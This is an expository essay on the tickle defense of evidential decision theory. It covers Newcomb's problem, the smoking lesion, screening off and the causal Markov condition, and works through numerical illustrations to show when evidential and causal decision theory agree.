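# The Tickle Defense and Newcomb-Like Problems with a Common Cause

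## Evidential and causal decision theory, common causes and screening off

The tickle defense is an argument in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It defends evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. An old objection to EDT is that some acts are bad news but do no harm. Suppose that smoking were harmless, and that a gene caused both the urge to smoke and lung cancer. Smoking would then be a sign of cancer without causing it, yet EDT seems to forbid it. Causal decision theory (CDT), the main rival, tells the agent to choose the act she expects to cause the best results, and so allows smoking. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker who can feel the urge, or "tickle", already has the bad news, so smoking gives her no further evidence of cancer. How well this reply works depends on what the two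 theories compute and on how a hidden cause influences a choice.

### Two formulas for expected value

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both describe a decision in terms of the acts open to the agent, the states the world may be in, and the outcome each act would have in each state. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and each state a probability, which measures how strongly she believes the world is in that state. The expected value of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. EDT and CDT differ in which probabilities they use.

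The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the choice matters. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying would only spoil her fun, whether she is going to pass or fail. Not studying therefore *dominates* studying, meaning that it is better in every state. But she forgets that passing depends on studying. Her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The utilities are 1 for passing without fun, 5 for passing with fun, −8 for failing without fun and −2 for failing with it. When these are weighted by the chances that go with each act, studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

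EDT makes a general rule of this correction. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

where u is utility and P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of state Sᵢ conditional on the act, that is, P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). Richard Jeffrey worked out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The weights in his formula record what the act is evidence for, and evidence can come without influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, to take a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, though the first toss does nothing to the second.

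CDT uses the plain probabilities of the states:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) × u(A & Sᵢ)

In CDT, a state must be something that the act cannot influence. David Lewis, who gave the theory one of its standard forms in 1981, took the states to be full hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The student therefore cannot treat "I will pass" as a state, because studying affects whether she passes. If she instead uses states such as "I will pass if I study and fail if I do not", CDT also recommends studying. Other causal decision theorists use the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to study, I would pass". These versions agree in cases that meet their background assumptions, and their differences matter little to the dispute over tickles.

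### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, came up with the puzzle in which the two formulas give different results. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

An agent has two boxes in front of her. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone, or both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this, including that he is usually right.

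| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right nine times in ten, whichever choice people make. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works out what follows for EDT:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

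EDT therefore favours taking only the closed box, by a wide margin. CDT treats the contents of that box as a state, because nothing the agent does now can change them. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking the closed box alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so CDT favours taking both whatever the value of p. Taking both pays $1,000 more in either state, and unlike in the student's case, the act does not influence which state obtains.

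EDT prefers one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, since the two options have equal evidential value at that accuracy. Gallow's review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, uses a predictor who is right in only 60 per cent of cases. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that someone could build a good enough predictor today from ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices.

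Those who take one box argue that most people who did so left with a million, while most who took both left with a thousand. Those who take both argue that a friend who had looked inside the closed box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The two sides disagree about when dominance reasoning is valid. Scientific American (1974) reported that many readers who wrote in about the puzzle thought it valid only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which they are not in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists reply that causal independence is enough. On their view, the student went wrong because studying would have changed her result, not because it would also have been a sign of it.

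Philosophers have argued over evidential and causal decision theory for more than fifty years without settling the dispute. The tickle defense is interesting partly because it tries to avoid that dispute. If an agent who knows enough about herself finds the states probabilistically independent of her acts wherever they are causally independent, both theories allow her to reason by dominance.

### What makes a problem Newcomb-like

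According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of a Newcomb problem is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that the act does not promote, so the problem need not involve boxes or a predictor. More broadly, a decision is Newcomb-like when the act is evidence about something it does not cause, so that EDT and CDT *can* disagree. Some writers, including José Luis Bermúdez, as Gallow explains, require that the two theories actually disagree. Bermúdez contends that in realistic cases the agent can learn all the readily available facts about the prediction before she chooses, so nobody ever faces a Newcomb problem in his sense. Ellery Eells, who gave the tickle defense its most general form, took closely related reasoning to vindicate EDT, not to show that Newcomb problems do not exist. Much of the difference between the two philosophers comes from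 how they define a Newcomb problem.

A definition can also decide the issue against the tickle defense. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem is that nothing the agent knows may alter her probability that the prediction is correct, given her act. This includes private knowledge, even a first inclination towards one box or a half-remembered argument for two. Under this condition, a tickle cannot, by definition, weaken the link between act and prediction. A defender of EDT will want to know whether an agent who reflects on her own beliefs and desires could ever satisfy the condition.

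Such a correlation may arise because someone predicts the agent's act, or because a common cause produces both the act and an outcome she cares about. In medical cases, a bodily condition causes both a habit and a disease, with no prediction involved. In prediction cases, a second person deliberately fits the outcome to the act he expects. Since he cannot see the future, something in the agent when she was examined must have shaped both his prediction and her later choice. Huttegger therefore finds it reasonable to suppose a common cause in Newcomb's problem too.

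Even so, a tickle defense that appeals to felt urges has more support in the medical cases than in Newcomb's problem. A medical story usually names the common cause and suggests how it works, most often by making the habit attractive, and the correlation comes from statistics about people who mainly did what they felt like doing. Newcomb's story stipulates that the forecast tracks the choice, but it doesn't specify the mechanism or whether the forecast would still track the choice of an agent who thought hard and reconsidered.

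### Causal graphs and screening off

In the standard example of a common cause, a fall in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and, soon afterwards, causes a storm. The falling barometer is good evidence of a storm but does not cause it. As Papineau (1978) puts the intuition, rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen.

A causal graph represents this with one variable for each factor and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

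barometer reading ← air pressure → storm

The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*. Air pressure is the parent of both the reading and the storm, and no arrow joins the reading to the storm. The arrows may not form a loop, since nothing can be its own cause. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If we added the condensation of water vapour, it would go on the path between pressure and the storm.

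Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956, introduced the term *screening off* for what happens to the evidence once the common cause comes to light. X screens off A from C when, once X is known, learning A does not change the probability of C:

P(C | A & X) = P(C | X)

A forecaster who has measured the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, because the reading was informative only as a clue to the pressure.

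Screening off also occurs along a chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of unprotected sex, which causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, we would expect those who caught it through unprotected sex to be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way. The infection thus screens off unprotected sex from AIDS. Chains matter for the tickle defense because an urge is supposed to lie between the hidden cause and the act in the same way.

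### The causal Markov condition

Reichenbach's observation about forks and chains generalizes to graphs of any size. The *causal Markov condition* is the principle that a variable, given its parents, is probabilistically independent of everything it does not cause. An equivalent statement gives the joint probability of all the variables as a product with one factor for each:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = Πᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

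For the weather this reads

P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

The product follows from the probability calculus and the Markov condition. The calculus alone lets us write the joint probability as P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure & reading), whatever causes what. Since the storm does not cause the reading, and pressure is the storm's only parent, the Markov condition lets us drop the reading from the last factor. In a larger graph, we list causes before their effects and drop variables from every factor in the same way, until each variable is conditioned only on its parents.

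The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes two attitudes to the principle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats it as a mathematical theorem, which holds if each variable's parents and a random error fix its value and the errors are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it as an empirical assumption that a great many systems seem to satisfy and that researchers rely on whenever they draw a causal conclusion from a randomized trial.

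The screening-off condition has known exceptions. Measurements on a pair of entangled particles can match perfectly although no local common cause screens off one result from the other. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the condition need not hold where causes leave their effects truly undetermined, and *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* proposes a model for medicine that departs from it. The condition can also fail because the variables are badly chosen. If the graph leaves out a common cause or records it too coarsely, some correlation will remain. A forecaster who knows only that the pressure is "low" can still learn from the barometer how low it is. The same could happen to an agent who notices that she has a craving but is unsure how strong it is.

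### A common cause at breakfast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also works through a decision with the same structure as the barometer case. Cheryl believes that she has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and to give her a migraine. Each has probability 0.9 on a day with the deficiency and 0.1 on a day without it. Eating the banana does not affect whether she gets a migraine. She gains one unit of utility from a banana and loses twenty from a migraine.

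Eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency, so the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 if she eats one and about 0.12 if she does not. Under EDT, the value of eating is about −12 and the value of abstaining is about −2.4, so it seems she should abstain to avoid bad news. To apply CDT, we treat her act as an intervention and delete the arrow from the deficiency to the banana. The probability of a migraine is then 0.26 whatever she does. Eating now has a value of −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat the banana.

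Suppose Cheryl now takes a blood test before breakfast. If it shows a deficiency, the probability of a migraine is 0.9 with or without the banana, and EDT values eating at −17 and abstaining at −18. If it shows none, the values are −1 and −2. The deficiency screens off the banana from the migraine, so EDT gives the same advice as CDT whichever result she gets. This agreement comes from Cheryl's extra information and doesn't require deleting an arrow from the causal graph.

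The disagreement between the theories thus depends on what she doesn't know about herself. In the story, she has no introspective access to the deficiency and does not even notice a craving for bananas; perhaps she rushes out and grabs whatever is at hand. A more reflective eater could not feel her potassium level either, but she may well be able to tell what she wants. Eells assumed that a common cause leads a *rational* person to an act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If he was right, those beliefs and desires lie between the hidden cause and the choice, and she can take stock of them before she acts. This raises the question of whether an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires can face a common-cause problem in which EDT and CDT disagree.

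## The smoking lesion when the smoker can feel the craving

Medical examples are a good place to start on this question, and they are as old in print as Newcomb's problem.

### From Nozick's two careers to the smoking lesion

In Nozick's 1969 paper, a man, P, is choosing between an academic career and professional sport, and somewhat prefers the academic life. He does not know which of two men is his father. One had a fatal hereditary disease and an inherited tendency to choose an intellectual life, and the other had neither. Choosing the academic career is therefore a sign that P will die of the disease, although the choice cannot cause it. Nozick thought it absurd for P to become an athlete to avoid the sign.

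A footnote to the example already contains much of the later tickle defense. P prefers the academic life, and Nozick observed that this preference should be as strong a sign of the tendency as the choice itself. Taking up sport to escape the bad news would therefore not make P any less likely to have the tendency. To repair the example, Nozick wanted an inherited tendency that could be detected only from a person's parents' genes or his actual decisions, not from his preferences. The tendency would also have to be unlikely in someone who decided against the act only because of what it would indicate. Nozick was not sure that anyone could work out the details coherently.

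He had presented such cases as a conflict between dominance reasoning and maximizing expected utility. According to Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Robert Stalnaker seems to have been the first to describe them as a conflict between two kinds of expected utility, in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in a 1978 paper. From then on, a medical case could count against EDT without counting against expected utility in general.

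Smoking became the usual example because of a real controversy. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a person's genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer, which would explain the correlation even if smoking were harmless. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but Fisher's hypothesis made a convenient thought experiment. The doctoral dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's, along with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits the lesion version to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980) and places the lesion in the arteries. Other writers keep the gene, which makes no difference to the argument.

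### Why the example seemed to refute EDT

In the standard smoking lesion, an agent knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated. She believes that this is entirely because a lesion causes cancer and, separately, a craving that leads people to smoke. She would rather smoke than abstain, whether or not she is going to get cancer, but she cares far more about not getting cancer. The causal graph is

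smoking ← craving ← lesion → cancer

CDT therefore favours smoking, while EDT seems to favour abstaining.

A weak correlation can be enough for this to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer worth $1,000,000. With those stakes, an agent who follows EDT gives up smoking if it is associated with an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points in her probability of cancer.

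Critics of EDT valued the example because it is less controversial than Newcomb's problem. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), reports that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong choice. Lewis complained that EDT commends a policy of "managing the news" about matters the agent cannot control. Causal decision theorists then use the example to argue for their answer to Newcomb's problem. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe the usual argument, giving up smoking because of the lesion is plainly irrational, so by analogy it is irrational to leave the $1,000 behind.

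A defender of EDT who is happy to take one box can refuse to treat Newcomb's problem as an objection, a response Sobel calls "stonewalling". Stonewalling is much harder in the smoking lesion case. The tickle defense instead denies that EDT tells the smoker to abstain.

### The reply and its name

The reply depends on how the lesion leads people to smoke. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* discusses a version with a gene and says that the gene most plausibly gives people a strong desire to smoke, which they can usually notice. An agent who feels this desire can infer that she probably has the gene, and one who doesn't can infer that she probably lacks it. In either case, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. The reply therefore assumes that the agent believes the gene works through desire and that she knows what she desires.

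The usual story doesn't rule out the smoker feeling the craving. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the agent cannot directly observe the lesion, but in their version the lesion makes people love smoking, and she may well have noticed that she loves it. They grant in a footnote that the tickle defense gives a version of EDT on which the agent smokes, but they think the example still exposes a weakness in the theory.

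It is not settled who first called the felt urge a "tickle". Lewis wrote of "the Tickle Defence" in 1981, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, and Sobel was writing of "tickle defenses" by 1986. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, in which the agent feels a tickle in his left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Huttegger uses the same story only as an illustration. Neither cites an earlier source for the story, so it is weak evidence of the word's origin.

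The tickle in the finger is also a misleading model for the craving in that it makes the agent certain of what is in the box, so her choice can give her no further evidence about it. A craving is only an imperfect sign of the lesion, since some people have the craving without the lesion and others have the lesion without the craving. Even an imperfect sign can screen off smoking from cancer, as the figures below show.

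### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented. One person in five has the lesion. The probability of a craving is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. The probability of smoking is 0.8 with the craving and 0.1 without it, whether or not the person has the lesion. The probability of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.01 without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100. A population of 10,000 then divides as follows.

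| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 1,440 | 640 | 69% |
| Craving, abstains | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| No craving, smokes | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| No craving, abstains | 180 | 6,480 | 2.7% |

Take an agent who knows these statistics but has not yet asked herself whether she has a craving. There are 2,820 smokers in the table, and 1,460 of them have the lesion, which is about 52 per cent. Of the 7,180 abstainers, 540 have it, or about 7.5 per cent. Her probabilities of cancer are therefore

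P(cancer | smoke) = 0.518 × 0.9 + 0.482 × 0.01 ≈ 0.47

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.075 × 0.9 + 0.925 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08

and the evidential values of her two acts are

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(cancer | smoke) ≈ −37.1

V(abstain) = −100 × P(cancer | abstain) ≈ −7.7

EDT favours abstaining by a wide margin. CDT uses her unconditional probability of cancer, 0.188, for both acts, so it values smoking at −8.8 and abstaining at −18.8.

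Now suppose that she stops to think and notices a craving. Only the people in the top two rows are like her. Among them, 1,440 of the 2,080 smokers have the lesion, and so do 360 of the 520 abstainers. Both shares are 69 per cent, so her probability of cancer is about 0.63 whichever she does:

V(smoke) ≈ 10 − 62.6 = −52.6

V(abstain) ≈ −62.6

If she finds no craving, the bottom two rows apply. The lesion is present in 20 of the 740 smokers and 180 of the 6,660 abstainers, which is 2.7 per cent of each group. Her probability of cancer is about 0.03 either way, and the values are 6.6 for smoking and −3.4 for abstaining. Whether or not she feels the craving, EDT now favours smoking by 10 units, the same margin as CDT.

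### Why the bad news lies in the craving

Before the smoker checked whether she had a craving, smoking was bad news because it suggested that she had one. About 74 per cent of the smokers in the table have a craving, compared with only 7 per cent of the abstainers. When she feels the craving, her probability of cancer rises from 0.19 to 0.63, even though she has not yet smoked. Abstaining would not lower that probability, because the 520 people who had the craving and resisted it have the lesion exactly as often as the people who gave in.

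An agent who feels no craving is less likely to have the lesion, and in the illustration, choosing to smoke would not change that probability. People without the craving may still smoke out of curiosity or to keep a friend company, but they do so at the same rate with or without the lesion, because the lesion leads to smoking only through the craving. Smoking may be worth less than 10 units to someone who feels no urge for it, or even be unpleasant, but this would change the margin by the same amount under EDT and CDT.

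Khan sets out the reasoning in general terms for a gene that makes people enjoy cigarettes. Applied to the lesion, it runs:

P(smoke | craving & lesion) = P(smoke | craving & no lesion)

P(lesion | craving & smoke) = P(lesion | craving & abstain)

P(cancer | craving & smoke) = P(cancer | craving & abstain)

The first line holds because the lesion affects smoking only through the craving. In the illustration, both sides equal 0.8. The second line follows from the first because probabilistic independence is symmetric, so if the lesion makes no difference to the probability of smoking, smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion. The third line follows because cancer depends on the lesion and not on smoking. The same three lines hold for an agent who knows she has no craving.

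Any rates strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 0.8 and 0.1, as long as people with the same craving smoke equally often with and without the lesion. Eells's general argument replaces the craving with everything the agent believes and desires, and it depends on premises of its own.

### Why a realistic lesion would act through desire

Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that the story is more plausible if the lesion works through the agent's desires and beliefs, since bodily states often change what people want. Smoking, for example, is thought to strengthen the desire to smoke by activating the mesolimbic pathway, the brain's "reward" system, and Ahmed suggests that many other addictive drugs may do something similar.

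The comparison is inexact, because a cigarette that strengthens an existing habit is different from a lesion that makes someone want her first cigarette. But it shows that the body can ordinarily cause an act through something the agent can feel. A lesion that made people smoke without making smoking more attractive to them would need a more unusual mechanism.

EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so the defense depends on what she believes about the mechanism. If she believes that the lesion acts through cravings, the calculation above applies to her even if she is mistaken. Facts about addiction support the defense by making that belief reasonable.

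Ahmed's claim is about *realistic* cases, and *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* objects that realism is beside the point. If there is a coherent case in which EDT makes a clearly bad recommendation, the theory is in trouble, however unlikely the case. This objection is fair, since the theory is supposed to hold for every rational agent. But the smoking lesion attracted critics because it seemed close to ordinary life and people agreed about it, and relying on unrealistic cases gives up some of that appeal. Perhaps people agree that the agent should smoke partly because they imagine someone who already knows that she wants to. If a critic removes that knowledge, or has the lesion act by some other route, we would have to ask again whether smoking is so obviously right.

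### Cravings that come in degrees

Real cravings vary in strength, so an agent may know that she wants a cigarette without knowing how badly. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis allows that a partly rational agent "cannot quite tell the strengths" of her beliefs and desires before she acts.

Dividing the cravings in the illustration into strong and mild shows why strength matters. Of the 1,800 people with both the lesion and a craving, 1,500 have a strong craving and 300 a mild one. Of the 800 with a craving but no lesion, 200 have a strong craving and 600 a mild one. Smoking rates of 0.9 for people with a strong craving and 0.4 for people with a mild one replace the earlier figure of 0.8.

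EDT again favours abstaining if the agent knows only that she has *some* craving. Smoking would be evidence that her craving is strong, and strong cravings are more common among people with the lesion. Among people with cravings, 78 per cent of the smokers have the lesion, against 46 per cent of the abstainers. Her probability of cancer is about 0.70 if she smokes and 0.42 if she abstains.

The remedy is for her to notice how strong the craving is. Once she knows this, her probability of cancer is about 0.80 if the craving is strong and about 0.31 if it is mild, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is again ahead by 10 units in both cases. The result would be the same however many grades of craving we distinguished, provided that the agent knew her grade and the lesion affected smoking only through the craving.

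She also doesn't need to know exactly how strong her craving is. Since smoking adds 10 to her utility and cancer subtracts 100, EDT favours smoking if the gap between her probability of cancer given that she smokes and given that she doesn't is below 0.1. A rough idea of the craving's strength may be enough to bring the gap below that threshold. With the stakes that Yudkowsky and Soares choose, the gap would have to be below 0.001, and a rough idea would probably not be enough. The objection from degrees is therefore most serious when the harm is grave and the pleasure slight, as they are in the usual version of the story.

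A defender of EDT can answer that the agent already needs a fairly exact view of her desires to work out the values of her acts. In the illustration, she has to say that avoiding cancer matters ten times as much to her as smoking. If her craving is simply how much she wants to smoke, then she must already have measured it to give that figure accurately. The answer is less convincing if a craving can also pull her towards a cigarette in a way that her estimate of smoking's value doesn't capture.

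## The general argument and the causal Markov condition

A hidden cause such as a lesion might give an agent a craving, but it could also change what she believes about cigarettes or make her care less about her health. To cover all such cases, defenders of EDT replace the craving in their argument with all of the agent's beliefs and desires. They also have to explain how to get from a claim about what causes her act to a conclusion about what it is evidence for.

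### Three versions of the argument

Eells presented his version in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982, reissued in 2016). He assumed that a common cause influences a rational person's acts through her beliefs and desires. In the passage that Huttegger quotes, he also assumed that the agent believes this herself. The argument needs this second assumption to apply to EDT, because EDT uses the agent's own probabilities. Eells then argued that a sophisticated agent always has a metatickle available, which is a proposition that describes her beliefs and desires and screens off her act from the common cause.

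In chapter 4 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed reduces the argument to two premises. The *mental causation premise* is that the undesirable event leads to the act only through the beliefs and desires the agent has before she decides. The *transparency premise* is that she knows enough about those beliefs and desires that her act gives her no further evidence about them. Ahmed concludes that she will not regard either option as evidence of the undesirable event.

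In *A Typology of Newcomb-like Problems*, Treutlein and Oesterheld (2018) start by listing ways to cause a rational agent's act, which are to change her beliefs, her desires or her decision algorithm (her decision rule). They hold that an agent who follows EDT knows enough about her beliefs and desires that her act gives her no further evidence about either. They therefore consider a Newcomb-like problem incoherent if its common cause influences only beliefs and desires.

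| | How the common cause reaches the act | What the agent knows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | Through beliefs and desires that make the act rational, as she herself believes | A metatickle describing her beliefs and desires | Given the metatickle, EDT and CDT agree |
| Ahmed | Only through her beliefs and desires before the decision | Enough about them for her act to be no further evidence about them | She takes neither option to be evidence of the harm |
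| Treutlein and Oesterheld | Through beliefs, desires or the decision rule | Enough about her beliefs and desires for her act to be irrelevant to them | Problems that use only beliefs and desires are incoherent |

Treutlein and Oesterheld differ from Ahmed mainly in how they treat the decision rule. They allow that a common cause might change it, and they do not call such problems incoherent. Ahmed's mental causation premise rules out this influence, so his argument doesn't apply to problems that include it. Eells thought that a rational agent could disregard it. In a passage that Khan quotes, he reasoned that her training, genetic make-up and whatever else made her rational would have an "overwhelming" influence on how she chooses, and that the common cause's influence would be insignificant in comparison. This is plausible for a gene that makes people like cigarettes. But a slight influence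 can still leave a slight correlation, which is enough for EDT to forbid the act when the harm is grave enough.

Ahmed also requires less self-knowledge than a complete metatickle would provide. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether her craving is a seven or an eight out of ten, but people smoke equally often at both strengths. Smoking would give her no evidence about which it is, so the transparency premise holds even though she is unsure how strong her craving is.

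Huttegger also complains that Eells left it unclear whether the metatickle describes the attitudes an agent starts with or those she forms as she deliberates. The two can differ, because taking stock of one's beliefs may change them. A smoker who notices her craving becomes more confident that she has the lesion, and this belief was not among those she took stock of. The change is fairly harmless in the medical cases, because her new belief comes from her old ones and her reasoning about them. It does not give the lesion a second way to influence her choice.

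### Deriving the result

Let A be the act, C the common cause and O the harmful outcome. Let M stand for the agent's beliefs and desires, with one value m for each complete set of them that she might have. If the mental causation premise is true and the act does not cause the harm, the graph is

act A ← beliefs and desires M ← common cause C → outcome O

Other things, such as the price of cigarettes, may influence the act too. We can leave them out of the graph and treat them as chance, provided they have no connection with C or O.

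The only parent of A in the graph is M, and A causes neither C nor O. By the causal Markov condition, therefore, for every value m

P(A | m & C) = P(A | m)

P(A | m & O) = P(A | m)

In words, once we know what someone believes and desires, learning that she has the lesion or that she will get cancer does not help us to predict whether she smokes. As with the craving, the same holds in the other direction:

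P(C | A & m) = P(C | m)

P(O | A & m) = P(O | m)

The transparency premise supplies the other half of the argument. If the act is no further evidence about the agent's beliefs and desires, then for every m

P(m | A) = P(m)

To find the probability of the outcome given the act, we average over all the beliefs and desires she might have, and then substitute:

P(O | A) = Σₘ P(O | A & m) × P(m | A) = Σₘ P(O | m) × P(m) = P(O)

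The act therefore makes no difference to her probability of the outcome. Given the Markov condition, mental causation ensures that the act is evidence about the outcome only insofar as it indicates her beliefs and desires, and transparency ensures that it indicates nothing new about them.

Khan's derivation covers the special case in which the agent knows her beliefs and desires for certain. Khan first derives that the act is irrelevant to the common cause, and then that it is irrelevant to the state of the world. The second step needs separate support, because an act that is irrelevant to the lesion could still be evidence of cancer if it were connected with cancer in some other way. Khan therefore applies the Markov condition at the outcome as well as at the act, whereas the derivation above applies it only at the act.

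*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a graphical account of how the theories differ, and it fits this result. A *backdoor path* is a route from the act to the outcome that begins by going backwards along an arrow into the act. Here it runs from A back to M, back to C and then forward to O. EDT conditions on the act, so the act can be evidence of the outcome along the backdoor path. CDT cuts the arrow into the act, as it did for Cheryl and her banana. An agent who follows EDT can reach the same result without cutting the arrow if she has observed a variable that blocks the path. In the paper's example, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and seeing the contents blocks the path, so EDT recommends taking both. In the tickle defense, the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires blocks it.

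### Why the two theories then agree

If the outcome either occurs or does not, the evidential value of the act is

V(A) = P(O | A) × u(A & O) + P(not-O | A) × u(A & not-O)

Since the act makes no difference to the probability of O, we can replace both conditional probabilities with unconditional ones:

V(A) = P(O) × u(A & O) + P(not-O) × u(A & not-O) = U(A)

This is CDT's formula, with O and not-O as states that the act cannot influence. The same substitution works for the other option, so both theories rank the options in the same order and by the same margin.

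The equation compares EDT and CDT for one set of probabilities, but it doesn't show that those probabilities are the right ones. Sobel built a case to exploit this. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but has decided to stay in his seat because he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. He thinks he is very suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will go if and only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT favours going.

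Sobel then supposes that the man deliberates as Eells recommended in his later work, recalculating as his inclinations change. The more he inclines towards going, the more confident he becomes that there is popcorn. He may end up nearly certain that there is popcorn whether he goes or stays. His act then gives him no evidence about whether there is popcorn, as proponents of the tickle defense claim, and EDT favours going. CDT would also favour going given these final probabilities. But he began nearly sure that there was no popcorn, and all he has learned since is that following EDT inclined him to go. Sobel concludes that staying is the only sensible course.

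This difficulty doesn't arise in the smoking lesion problem, because smoking dominates abstaining. Once the act is irrelevant to cancer, smoking is better whatever probability the agent gives to cancer, even a mistaken one. But going for popcorn is better only if there is some, so the man's choice depends heavily on his final probabilities.

A defender of EDT can also question whether Sobel's man used the right self-knowledge. If the signal works by giving him a new urge to go, he could check for that urge before he starts to deliberate. If he finds none, he should remain nearly sure that there is no popcorn, and going would not change his mind. The derivation then applies from the beginning, and EDT recommends staying. If the signal leaves no trace he could notice, the transparency premise is false of him at the start. The popcorn case is therefore a stronger objection to the hope that repeated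 calculation can replace self-knowledge than to the derivation.

### Removing the Markov condition

The mental causation premise is about causes, while EDT uses probabilities. The derivation moves from causes to probabilities in the line P(A | m & O) = P(A | m), which only the causal Markov condition justifies. Every later step follows from the probability calculus and transparency.

In the earlier illustration, 1,800 of the 2,600 people with cravings have the lesion, and 80 per cent of people with cravings smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Suppose an agent's beliefs violate the condition because she expects 80 per cent of those with the lesion to smoke but only 60 per cent of those without it. She still believes that the lesion affects smoking only through cravings, and she knows that she has a craving. On her figures, 75 per cent of the smokers with cravings have the lesion, against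 53 per cent of the abstainers. Her probability of cancer is about 0.68 if she smokes and 0.48 if she abstains, a large enough gap for EDT to favour abstaining.

Her probabilities are mathematically consistent, and they don't contradict her causal beliefs unless we add a principle linking causes to probabilities. Causal claims alone determine only which arrows belong in the graph, so an agent could accept the whole graph and still believe in a correlation that no arrow explains. Most of us would tell her to look for an explanation. Perhaps the lesion has a second route to smoking, or perhaps "craving" is too coarse a description of what it does. The Markov condition turns this reaction into a rule. If M is the only parent of A, then A must be uncorrelated with its non-effects once M is known.

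Eells at first assumed that the common cause forms a *conjunctive fork* with its joint effects. In a conjunctive fork, a term from Reichenbach, the cause makes each effect more probable, and both its presence and its absence screen the effects off from each other. In 1986, Eells and Sober offered a defense without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. They say their new rationale shows that EDT's assumptions are about the nature of rational deliberation, not the nature of causality.

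An invented example shows why a conjunctive fork is not needed. Suppose that the lesion has an even chance of producing both a craving and cancer, and otherwise produces neither. Nothing else in the body determines which outcome occurs, and people without the lesion get neither. The lesion then does not screen off smoking from cancer. If 80 per cent of people with the craving smoke and 10 per cent of those without it do, then among people with the lesion, 89 per cent of the smokers get cancer but only 18 per cent of the abstainers. An agent who knew only that she had the lesion would still find smoking bad news.

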